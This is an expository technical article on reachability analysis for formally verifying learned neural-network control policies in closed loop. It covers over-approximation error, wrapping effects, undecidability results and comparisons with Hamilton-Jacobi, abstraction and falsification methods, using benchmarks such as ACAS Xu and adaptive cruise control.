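# Reachability Analysis for Verifying Learned Policies in Closed Loop: What Scales and What Is Given Up

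## What does it mean to verify a learned policy in closed loop?

A learned policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that maps the measured state of a physical system to a control action, such as how hard to brake or how much torque to apply to a joint. Control engineers call the physical system the plant and the policy the controller. The plant and controller form a closed loop when each action changes the state on which the next action depends. Verifying the policy in closed loop means proving, for a mathematical model of the plant and controller together, that every run from a specified set of starting states meets a specified requirement. Reachability analysis does this by computing a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can enter, then comparing that set with the states the loop must avoid or reach.

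People want proofs about learned policies because of how these policies are produced. An engineer who writes a control law by hand can usually explain it, whereas training only adjusts many parameters until the policy performs well on sampled situations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the familiar weaknesses of learned policies: they are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly outside the conditions of training, and adversarial inputs can disrupt them.

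### The loop as an equation

The networks are mostly feedforward networks, which Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) define in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. A neuron takes inputs x1, …, xm and returns σ(c1·x1 + … + cm·xm + b), where σ is the activation function. Training determines the weights c1, …, cm and the bias b. A layer is a row of neurons with the same inputs, and the network is a chain of layers in which the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next.

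Three activation functions are common in this literature. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(y, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that flattens out towards 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape between −1 and 1. If σ were the identity everywhere, the network would reduce to a single linear function, so the nonlinearity of these functions makes the network expressive, but it also makes the network hard to analyse.

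A differential equation x′ = f(x, u) describes the plant, where x is the state and u the action. With a policy π that acted at every instant, the closed loop would be x′ = f(x, π(x)). Digital controllers do not work that way. They read the state at fixed intervals of length δ and keep the action constant in between, which is sample-and-hold control, or zero-order hold in the wording of Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Between the times kδ and (k+1)δ the loop therefore obeys

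x′(t) = f(x(t), π(x(kδ))),

and the plant runs on an action computed from a state that is up to δ seconds old. Write g for the function that takes the state at one sampling instant to the state at the next. The whole loop then shrinks to x(k+1) = g(x(k)), where k counts control steps.

### One car following another

The adaptive cruise control benchmark is a small example with all these parts. It belongs to ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which tool developers run their verifiers on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives its current form. A learned policy controls the ego car, which follows a lead car. The six state variables are the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. Each car's acceleration a lags behind the commanded acceleration a_c, following a′ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001·v², where v is the car's velocity and the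 last term is air drag.

The policy is a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the ego car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. Its one output is the ego car's a_c, which it renews every 0.1 s. The starting states fill a box:

| At time 0 | Lead car | Ego car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
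| Velocity | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

The lead car then brakes with a_c = −2. For the next 5 s, or 50 control steps, the distance D_rel between the cars must never fall below D_safe = 10 + 1.4·v_ego, which is a much stricter requirement than avoiding a collision.

At the start, the distance is at least 79 and the required distance is at most 52.28. A rough calculation from the equations puts the distance at about 67 after 5 s if the ego car starts in the worst corner of the box and holds its speed, so holding speed would be safe. A proof has to show that the network does not speed up enough to use up the margin from any starting state in the box.

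### Reachable sets and reach-avoid specifications

Let I be the set of initial states, here the box in the table. The reachable set R(k) contains every state the loop can be in at step k after starting anywhere in I. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, define it by recursion:

R(0) = I, and R(k+1) = { g(x) : x in R(k) }.

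Checking a continuous plant only at the sampling instants is not enough, because a car can come too close between two readings. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) therefore defines the reachable set over a time interval as the union of the reachable sets at all times within it.

The horizon is the finite time, or number of steps, up to which the check runs. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan defend a finite horizon on practical grounds, arguing that engineers often know that any failure would appear within a certain time, and that drifting parameters can make the model invalid in the long run. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that with no bound on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Their proof works even for a plant that only returns the network's output as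 the next state.

The usual form of requirement is the reach-avoid specification. In the version of Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, it names a goal set G, an unsafe set A(k) for each step, and a horizon of T steps, and it has two parts:

- Reach: for every x in I there is a step k ≤ T at which the run from x is in G.
- Avoid: for every step k ≤ T, R(k) and A(k) have no state in common.

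The word order in the first part matters because runs from different starting states may arrive at different times. The cruise control problem uses only the second part, where A(k) is the set of states in which D_rel < D_safe. Another ARCH-COMP problem uses both parts. A robot that starts near (3, 3) must avoid a square obstacle and be inside a square around the origin at six seconds.

The sets R(k) are forward reachable sets, which follow the loop forward from I. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes forward analysis as the predominant approach. A backward reachable set starts from the goal or the unsafe set and contains the earlier states from which the loop reaches it.

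### Why simulation does not settle it

The easier alternative is to simulate many runs and look for a bad one. This is common in industry and finds faults. But the box of starting states contains infinitely many points and each run tests only one, so the states in between remain untested however many runs are safe.

How much this matters depends on how rare the bad runs are, and they can be very rare. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system that switches between four modes, and only 6 of 5,000 random runs entered one of the modes. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

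The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the policy as a large lookup table, then compressed the table into 45 ReLU networks in an early prototype. Once a second, the networks output either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched the closed loop backward from near mid-air collisions and found encounters that lead to them. To test whether simulation would also have found such encounters, they simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier risk evaluation, and repeated this a hundred times.

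With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe runs on average, so sampling did reveal a problem. When the altitudes differed at first and then converged, the average was 0.07, or about seven unsafe runs in 150 million, so at least 93 of the 100 batches must have contained none. The sampled failures in this second case were also misleading about the speeds at which failures can occur. The protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in them, but Bak and Tran's search found an unsafe case at 964 feet per second.

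### Why checking the network alone does not settle it

Much of the work on neural network verification considers the network by itself and checks whether its output has certain properties for every input in a given set. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) calls this open-loop verification. The ACAS Xu networks were a prominent early example. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of that name and includes proofs that 42 of these networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead.

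The closed loop is unsafe, even though those proofs are undisputed. Bak and Tran found collisions, usually in less than a minute, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight. In one encounter, the networks correctly command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the protected aircraft is too slow for the turn to help. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the advice steers it back in. An input-output property covers a single evaluation of the network, so it doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to a turn or what the advice will be a second later.

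The converse experiment keeps the network and changes the plant. *NNV* (2020), a paper on a verification tool, does this with an earlier version of the cruise control problem. The network was trained on a linear model of the car and performed well with it, but its safety performance was significantly worse with a nonlinear model. All of the network's input-output properties were the same in both cases.

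### Soundness and the three verdicts

For most nonlinear loops, tools can't compute R(k) exactly, so they compute a larger set E(k) that contains it, called an over-approximation or enclosure. The tool starts with an E(0) that contains R(0), then builds each E(k+1) to contain g(x) for every x in E(k). By induction, E(k) contains R(k) at every step, so if no E(k) intersects the unsafe set, no reachable state is unsafe. A method is sound if, whenever it reports "verified", that result is correct for the model it was given.

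The last qualification matters in practice. Xie and Alanwar prove results about a discrete map, which for a continuous plant comes from a fixed numerical integration scheme. They explain which further error terms a tool would have to add to cover the continuous motion. The tool immrax, one of the four in the 2026 competition, cannot yet represent sample-and-hold. Its developers therefore analyse each benchmark as if the policy acted continuously, so even a sound proof does not cover the sampled loop.

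Verifiers return one of three verdicts, "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and the competition report both use these three. "Unknown" is the easiest to misunderstand, and it does not mean "probably unsafe".

In a cruise control example with invented numbers, suppose the true states at some moment lie on a line from distance 56 at speed 29 to distance 66 at speed 35. The required distances at the two ends are 50.6 and 59, and every state on the line is safe. If a tool stores distance and speed as separate ranges, 56 to 66 and 29 to 35, the resulting box includes distance 56 at speed 35, where the rule requires 59. The box therefore overlaps the unsafe set, although no run reaches that corner. The overlap alone doesn't distinguish this case from a real violation, which is why Xie and Alanwar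 write that such an answer "carries no information".

In the competition's spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but the enclosure computed by CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, grows explosively over the 40 s horizon, so the verdict is "unknown". Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a medical example with two versions of an automated insulin algorithm. The analysis proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours with the first version. It fails to prove this for the second, but that does not mean the glucose ever exceeds the bound.

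A verdict of "falsified" therefore needs separate evidence that an actual run, from an actual initial state, breaks the requirement. Tools usually look for such a run by simulation, but a simulator advances in finite steps and rounds its numbers, so a curve that only just crosses the boundary may be an artefact. When a random run violates the specification, CORA checks that run again with reachability analysis because, as its developers put it, "simulations are not sound". JuliaReach, another of the four tools, likewise picks a single initial point and encloses the run from it. If the whole enclosure lies inside the unsafe set at some moment, the violation is real. Bak and Tran searched a version of the loop with rounded states, so they replayed each candidate collision on the original networks. If the replay was safe, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

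## How is a reachable set computed, and where does the error come from?

Tools usually build the enclosures E(k) one control period at a time, and the result of each period is the starting point for the next. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* gives the cycle for sample-and-hold control:

1. Start from a set E(k) that contains every state the loop can be in at time kδ.
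2. Push E(k) through the network to get a set U(k) that contains π(x) for every x in E(k).
3. Combine the two into a set of state-action pairs. The simplest choice is the product, which pairs every x in E(k) with every u in U(k).
4. Push the pairs through the plant for one period. This gives a tube, which contains every state the plant passes through between kδ and (k+1)δ, and an end set for the instant (k+1)δ.
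5. Drop the action from the end set. What remains is E(k+1), and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 treats the action as an extra state variable with u′ = 0, because the action is constant within a period. The plant then has no free input, so an ordinary reachability tool for differential equations can handle it.

Computing the tube looks circular at first. To bound the motion over a period, a solver has to bound f over the states the plant visits, and it doesn't know those states yet. Solvers therefore guess a region and check the guess. In the simplest version, the solver has a starting set E and a duration h, picks a convex region F around E, and checks that

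E + [0, h]·f(F) lies inside F.

If moving from E at any of the speeds found on F, for any time up to h, always ends inside F, then no solution that starts in E leaves F before time h. For x′ = −x with E = [0.9, 1.1], h = 0.1 and the guess F = [0.7, 1.2], the speeds on F lie between −1.2 and −0.7, so the solutions stay between 0.78 and 1.1. That interval is inside F, so it is a valid tube, slightly larger than the true one, which runs from about 0.81 to 1.1. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) uses a sharper check with a long Taylor expansion, where only the last term depends on the guess.

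### Why the result is sound

Soundness follows by induction, as before, so only a single cycle needs checking. Suppose E(k) contains R(k), take any run and let x be its state at time kδ. Then:

- x is in E(k), so its action π(x) is in U(k).
- The pair (x, π(x)) is therefore in the set from step 3.
- The plant's motion from this pair stays in the tube for the whole period and ends in E(k+1).

This holds for every run, so E(k+1) contains R(k+1), and the tubes cover all the instants in between.

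*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) states the same result with two conditions: the action sets must be valid at every step, and the tubes must enclose the solutions of the differential equation. Neither condition limits the size of the sets, so a tool that returned the whole state space at every step would be sound but useless. The hard part is keeping the sets small. The proof needs only the state-action pairs (x, π(x)), but the product in step 3 also contains many pairs that never occur.

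### Dependency loss

A loop with one state variable is enough to show what these extra pairs cost. The plant is x′ = u, the period is 0.5, and the policy is a network with two neurons, π(x) = relu(−x) − relu(x), which equals −x for every x. Over one period,

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5·π(x(k)) = 0.5·x(k),

so a set that starts as [−1, 1] halves at every step.

We can now run the cycle with boxes, which in one dimension are intervals. For x in [−1, 1], each relu term lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies in [−1, 1], which is the exact range of the network. The error enters with the product, which pairs every state in [−1, 1] with every action in [−1, 1]. This includes state 1 with action 1, although the policy's action at state 1 is −1. From this pair the plant moves to 1.5. The new enclosure is [−1.5, 1.5], and each further step multiplies its width by 1.5 again.

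| Step | True set | Box enclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The policy steers every state towards zero, but the enclosure is consistent with a policy that drives states away from zero exponentially fast. The cause is dependency loss, the error from treating linked quantities as if they varied independently. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes the general form, in which the method treats each appearance of a variable in a calculation as a separate variable. Here x appears both as the state and inside π(x).

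The same thing can happen inside a network. The sum relu(x) + relu(−x) equals |x|, which lies between 0 and 1 for x in [−1, 1]. Adding the ranges of the two terms gives [0, 2], but a sum of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) calls the product approach excessively conservative because, outside pathological examples, a policy does not apply both of its extreme actions at every state. If a tool stored the relation u = −x instead of the range of u, it would compute x − 0.5x = 0.5x exactly. A real network has no such simple formula, so Huang and colleagues enclose the policy with a polynomial in x plus an error interval, which preserves part of the link between state and action.

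The loss can also prevent a proof that the loop reaches its goal. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, study the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. They divide the states into cells and assume that any action the network takes somewhere in a cell can occur anywhere in it. If a cell then appears among its own successors, the analysis can't rule out that the car stays there forever. With coarse cells, this happens on the part of the slope where full acceleration barely overcomes gravity and the car climbs slowly. They proved that the car always gets out, but only after splitting the problem cells until there were 341,523 cells in total.

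Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) measured the effect in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The policy they studied steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, which a second neural network generates. Starting from one cell of a grid, their baseline computes the range of the actions separately from the states and finds 18 cells that the aircraft might occupy one period later. An analysis that tracks how the action depends on the state finds 13, though some of that reduction comes from a more precise treatment of the plant.

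### The wrapping effect

With one state variable, an interval can fit the true reachable set exactly. With two or more, storing the set as a simple shape can add error even if every calculation is as tight as that shape allows.

The classic example comes from Ramon Moore, who pioneered interval methods for differential equations in the 1960s. The system x′ = y, y′ = −x rotates every point around the origin at constant speed, so a square of starting states keeps its shape and size. Zhang and Yap work through the example for a square with sides of 0.1. After a turn of 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The solver continues from this box, including the corners that contain no reachable states, so the next 45-degree turn enlarges the sides by another factor of √2. After eight turns, the true square is back where it began,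 but the box has sides of 0.1·(√2)⁸ = 1.6 and 256 times the area of the square.

Each box here is the smallest one that contains its set, so there is no dependency loss. All of the growth comes from repeatedly enclosing the set in a shape that does not fit it. Zhang and Yap also tried a solver that keeps the square's orientation between steps, and they covered the final set with small boxes to a fixed tolerance. The cover took 85 boxes at each of nine snapshots around the circle, with no growth. Avoiding this growth is the reason for using shapes that can tilt.

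*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the exact rule for how box widths change in loops of the form x(k+1) = A·x(k) + b, for a matrix A. Each step multiplies the true spread of the states by A, but it multiplies the box widths by |A|, which is A with all minus signs removed, because interval arithmetic adds up the worst cases of terms that actually cancel. Likewise, in the one-dimensional loop, the true factor per step is 1 − 0.5 and the box factor is 1 + 0.5.

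Revol's example is a small digital filter whose output settles near 14. The long-run growth factor per step is about 0.95 for A but 2.2 for |A|, so the box is 117 wide after ten steps and about 10³³ wide after a hundred. Richer shapes can have the same problem. Tools often have to simplify a shape that has become too complicated to store, and *RAZeR* (2026) shows that wrapping returns if they repeatedly do this by enclosing parts of the shape in boxes.

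A set can also bend, and then tilting the box doesn't help. Zhang and Yap take the system x′ = 0, y′ = x² and the straight segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). After one time unit, the segment has become the arc y = x². A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so any convex enclosure of this arc must contain (0, 1), the midpoint between its ends. Every point on the arc differs from (0, 1) by at least 0.618 in one coordinate. Even a perfect solver can't avoid this error if it has to return one convex set. It could return many small sets instead, but the number needed grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. Zhang and Yap's algorithm covers the arc with 213 boxes at a tolerance of 0.3 and needs 46,421 at a tolerance of 0.02.

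### Why exact sets do not rescue the method

For a ReLU network and a linear plant in discrete time, a tool can avoid enclosures. A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of zero, so if its input takes both signs over the current set, the tool splits the set where the input is zero. After the last layer, each piece has gone through a single linear function, and together the pieces form the exact set of actions.

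The number of pieces is a problem because it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* notes that a network with v neurons can produce at most 2^v convex sets. For a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons, the size of the cruise control policy, this limit is about 10³⁰.

The actual number of pieces can be far lower, since a neuron doesn't split the set if its input has the same sign everywhere in it. The two-neuron policy above could in principle produce four pieces but produces only two, one for positive x and one for negative x. However, the number of pieces can multiply with each time step. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) points out that applying a ReLU network T times is the same as applying one network made of T copies joined end to end. The worst case therefore rises from 2^v to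 2^(vT), and running a 100-neuron policy for 50 control steps is equivalent to applying a network of 5,000 neurons.

*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) gives an algorithm for such exact closed-loop sets, but the computation becomes intractable over long intervals because the number of pieces grows. The paper's fallback is to merge the pieces into their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This limits the number of sets, but the result is again an over-approximation, often a large one.

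*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) stores the pieces more compactly by encoding their union as one object with a binary variable for each neuron at each step. The network adds only k·v of these variables over k steps, so storage grows in proportion to the number of steps. But each combination of their values can represent a separate piece, and a solver may have to search exponentially many combinations to decide whether any piece touches the unsafe set. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) approximates some of the neurons that receive inputs of both signs and treats the rest exactly. Approximating all of them makes the sets too loose, so the method approximates only those that should matter little.

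Exact computation is also possible only in special cases. With a smooth activation function such as tanh or a nonlinear plant, the true reachable set generally has curved boundaries, so no finite collection of flat-sided pieces can represent it exactly.

### Why frequent control and long horizons make enclosures looser

A policy that acts more often tends to be harder to verify, although control engineers usually expect it to perform better because it responds to newer measurements. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a higher frequency means more steps over the same time span, and that error accumulates at each step, so tools can prove safety for a smaller part of the state space.

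How bad this gets depends on whether the error per step shrinks along with the period. It does in the one-dimensional loop, where the box grows by a factor of 1 + δ per step for a period of δ. After 5 s the box has reached ±57.7 for δ = 0.5, ±86.7 for δ = 0.25 and ±131.5 for δ = 0.05, and it would stay below ±e⁵, or about ±148, for any shorter period. The rotating square behaves similarly. Its sides grow by a factor of 16 per revolution when it is boxed every 45 degrees and 199 when it is boxed every 10 degrees, and the factor approaches about 535 as the turns get smaller.

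These limits are finite but grow exponentially with the horizon. Doubling the horizon squares the growth factor, so the limit rises from 148 after 5 s to about 22,000 after 10 s. Growth can be even faster with a realistic network, because a larger set of states usually makes the approximation of the network coarser, which enlarges the next set.

Some errors do not shrink with the period, and these are more damaging. Cai and colleagues found one when analysing an emergency braking policy, which has to stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. Their analysis divides the states into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every analysis step. When each step was one control period, the analysis could not prove any cell safe, not even those where the car is almost 60 m away and barely moving.

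A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 0.015 m during a period of 0.05 s. But if it starts at the edge of its cell, this movement takes it into the next one, and the analysis then adds that whole cell. The enclosure therefore advances 0.6 m per step, at least 40 times as far as the car. It reaches the obstacle after 99 steps, or about 5 s, while a real car at that speed would need more than three minutes.

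Cai and colleagues then analysed three control periods at a time and rounded less often. This proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe, while simulations found unsafe runs from 3,463, which left 38.7% undecided. Next, they made the policy act less often:

| Control frequency | Undecided cells, three periods at a time |
| --- | --- |
| 20 Hz | 38.7% |
| 10 Hz | 7.4% |
| 5 Hz | 3.5% |

The slower policies were slightly worse at braking. Simulations found 1.7% more unsafe cells at 10 Hz and 4.4% more at 5 Hz. So most of the undecided cells at 20 Hz were undecided because of the analysis, not the policy.

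Analysing several periods together is a general remedy. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which computes a new enclosure after every step. The rotating square shows why this can help, since two turns of 45 degrees make one of 90 degrees, after which the square is upright again and fits its box exactly. Revol applies the same idea to linear loops by computing a box only every k steps, with k large enough that the boxes stop growing.

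For the taxiing aircraft, the baseline analysis converges to a set of 661 cells that the aircraft may occupy. Tracking the link between state and action reduces this to 383 cells, and analysing two periods together reduces it to 240. But each additional period adds another copy of the network to the verifier's problem. In the braking example, which also includes the network that generates the camera images, analysing more than three periods together was impractical.

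## Why did reachability become the main scalable route?

Reachability analysis needs some justification, because its enclosures can grow at every step and it often returns "unknown". One justification is that no algorithm can solve the general verification problem, and even a small part of that problem is hard in the worst case. The other is that the alternatives also involve trade-offs.

### Two limits on what anyone can compute

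Schilling and Zimmermann proved that reachability over unlimited time is undecidable by building a closed loop that simulates a two-counter machine. This simple computer has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the machine. No algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether the machine ever stops.

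The loop has three state variables: the current line p and the two counters c and d. A ReLU network computes the next state, and the plant passes it on unchanged. For each line ℓ, the network needs a signal a that is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, one way to produce it is

a = relu(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·relu(p − ℓ) + relu(p − ℓ − 1).

If the instruction on line ℓ is to add one to c, the network adds a to both c and p. If the instruction is to jump to line m when c is zero, the new line number is

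p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·relu(a − c),

because relu(a − c) is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and c is zero. The network evaluates all the lines in parallel, but only the current one changes anything. The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and the target is any state in which p is the last line. The loop reaches the target exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm for unbounded reachability would also solve the halting problem.

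The construction requires only integer weights and six hidden layers, and a variant uses one wide hidden layer. It also starts from a single state. The difficulty therefore comes from the unlimited number of steps, not from a complicated plant or infinitely many starting states.

For some plants, such as those that switch between linear maps, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a procedure can still eventually detect any violation. It computes which states the loop reaches after one step, two steps and so on, and stops when it finds a target state. On a safe loop, it runs forever. If a sound method could confirm safety for all time on every safe loop, running it alongside this search would decide an undecidable question. So every sound method must fail to confirm some safe loops.

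With a finite horizon, the search always ends for these plants. But the analysis doesn't cover anything after the last step, T, so the user can't tell a machine that stops at step T + 1 from one that never stops. For most nonlinear plants, tools also need enclosures.

The other limit concerns the network on its own. *Reluplex* includes a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps any input in one flat-sided set to any output in another. Schilling and Zimmermann note that Sälzer and Lange later repaired the proof, mainly in how it represents real numbers. A solver can check an answer quickly once it knows which side of zero each neuron is on, but no known algorithm always finds the right combination in polynomial time.

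Over-approximation avoids this search. Where a neuron's input can have either sign, the tool replaces the neuron with a region that covers both cases, so a single pass through the network is enough. Li and colleagues say in their tutorial on the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN that such a pass takes about as much compute as a gradient calculation, the basic operation of training. If the description of each set stays the same size, T control steps take about T times as much compute as one. The drawback is that over-approximation can leave the tool with an "unknown" verdict.

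### What the alternatives prove and what they cost

In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues rank verification methods by the range of requirements they support. Discrete abstractions support the most, including requirements that something happen infinitely often. Reachability supports a narrower class that includes reach-avoid specifications. Certificate functions support the fewest, since they prove only that a system stays in a set or stabilizes. The authors rank the methods' scalability in the reverse order, with certificate functions first, reachability second as "moderately scalable" and discrete abstractions last.

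Their reachability class includes both Hamilton-Jacobi methods and set propagation, the step-by-step method described so far. The table separates these two because they scale very differently. It also includes falsification but doesn't rank it, because falsification cannot prove that a requirement holds.

| Route | What a success proves | What it needs | How the cost grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
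| Discrete abstraction | Almost any requirement over time | A finite model that covers the real behaviour | Exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Reaching or avoiding a set within the horizon | Plant equations and bounds on the policy | Exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Set propagation | Reaching or avoiding a set within the horizon, from one initial set | Plant equations and network weights | Roughly with the number of steps, if the sets stay simple |
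| Certificate function | Staying in a set, or convergence, for all time | A suitable function | With the search for the function and the check over a whole region |
| Falsification | That the requirement fails | A simulator | With the number of runs |

A discrete abstraction divides the state space into finitely many cells and records, as a graph, which cells the loop can move to from each one. A model checker explores this graph exhaustively and, because the graph is finite, can follow infinite runs around its cycles. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, stay out of a conference room while it is busy, and visit a break room at least once.

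These methods scale poorly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, and the six variables of the cruise control problem give 10¹². One early success, on a simulated quadrotor with a laser scanner, assumed linear dynamics. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption of a faithful discrete model "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and say these methods have attracted less attention as a result.

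### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value for every state instead of carrying one set forward. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies it to policies that are already fixed. Let l(x) be a function that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe states, such as the signed distance to an obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that a run from x reaches between time t and the horizon T under the worst disturbance d. A state is safe if V(x, 0) is positive. The other states form the backward reachable tube, from which the loop can enter the unsafe set within the horizon.

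The solver starts from V(x, T) = l(x) and works backward in time with the equation

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, where H = min over d of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d).

At every state and time, at least one of the two terms in the braces is zero. If the first is zero, the closest approach to danger may still lie ahead, and V stays constant along the worst-case motion. If the second is zero, the run is at its closest approach now.

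For example, if a car without brakes moves towards a wall at 1 m/s and x is its distance from the wall, then f = −1, l(x) = x, and the solution is V = x − (T − t). The time derivative of V is 1 and H is −1, so the first term is zero as required. At time 0, V is zero or negative for x ≤ T, so a car that starts within T metres of the wall hits it within T seconds.

The tube can have any shape that the grid can resolve, so the Hamilton-Jacobi method doesn't suffer from the wrapping effect. Lin and colleagues measured the benefit on a rover with three state variables and a policy with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The rover's measurements could be wrong by up to 0.5 m in position and 0.1 rad in heading. NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool, produced a tube with 1.9 times the volume of theirs for a horizon of 0.5 s and 3.2 times for 2.5 s. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while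 the Hamilton-Jacobi computation took about 27 s on one graphics processor, including the time for α,β-CROWN to bound the policy's actions.

This comparison favors the grid, though, partly because NNV put its sets back into a box at every step, as its documentation recommends, which lets wrapping accumulate. More importantly, the comparison involves only three state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables make a million points and six make a trillion. If computing time grew in proportion, the 10 s the solver took for the equation would become almost four months. A six-dimensional box takes only twelve numbers to store. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) find in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that set propagation generally scales better with the number of state variables, although it is less natural for backward analysis.

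Researchers have tried to avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate V. One approach learns it from simulated experience, much as reinforcement learning does, and needs no explicit model. Another uses the known plant equations and penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

Both approaches scale to larger systems, but they weaken the guarantee. A trained network can slightly overestimate the value at some states, and if the true value there is just below zero, the network labels unsafe states as safe. A proof that the error never exceeds ε would guarantee that states with a learned value above ε are safe. But proving such a bound over the whole state space is itself a verification problem.

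### Falsification

Falsification searches for a single run that breaks the requirement. An optimiser can score each simulated run by how close it came to a violation and use the scores to choose the next run. This works with almost any policy or simulator.

As with plain simulation, a search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe, even when its results look stable. In another rover experiment, with a conventional planning controller, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point, with random measurement errors. The estimate of the unsafe region had settled after a tenth of the runs, but it still missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found. For several of these states, the analysis also produced a run that ends in a collision.

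### What the first tools could reuse

When learned policies became common, half of the closed-loop problem already had mature software. SpaceEx could compute reachable sets for linear differential equations, and Flow\* and CORA could do so for nonlinear ones. Separately, machine learning researchers had developed ways to bound the outputs of a network, partly because of their interest in adversarial inputs. The first closed-loop verifiers connected the two:

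- In 2018, Xiang and Johnson computed a box around the outputs of a ReLU network and gave it to an existing reachability tool.
- In 2019, Verisig rewrote sigmoid networks as differential equations, so that Flow\* could analyse the whole loop.
- In the same year, Sherlock replaced ReLU networks with polynomials plus an error bound.
- ReachNN, also from 2019, extended the polynomial approach to networks that mix several kinds of activation function.

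The ReachNN paper shows that extending reachability analysis to learned policies required few new methods. Huang and colleagues used existing work on differential equations to enclose the plant's motion, and they describe enclosing the policy as the challenge. The developers of CORA and JuliaReach later added their own algorithms for networks. NNV, which appeared in 2020, was designed for neural networks, but in the rover comparison it still relied on CORA for the nonlinear plant.

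Speed alone is unlikely to explain the method's success. Manganaris and colleagues report that the early tools often had large over-approximation errors, and Huang and colleagues report that ReachNN took longer than Sherlock and Verisig. But these tools had a working plant solver from the start, and any later progress in analyzing plants or networks could improve them.

They also accepted an already trained policy. The user supplies the weights, the plant equations and the initial set, and does not have to retrain the network or construct a certificate function. Hamilton-Jacobi methods and discrete abstractions can do this too, so it is mainly an advantage over certificate-based methods.

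### Do certificate functions scale better?

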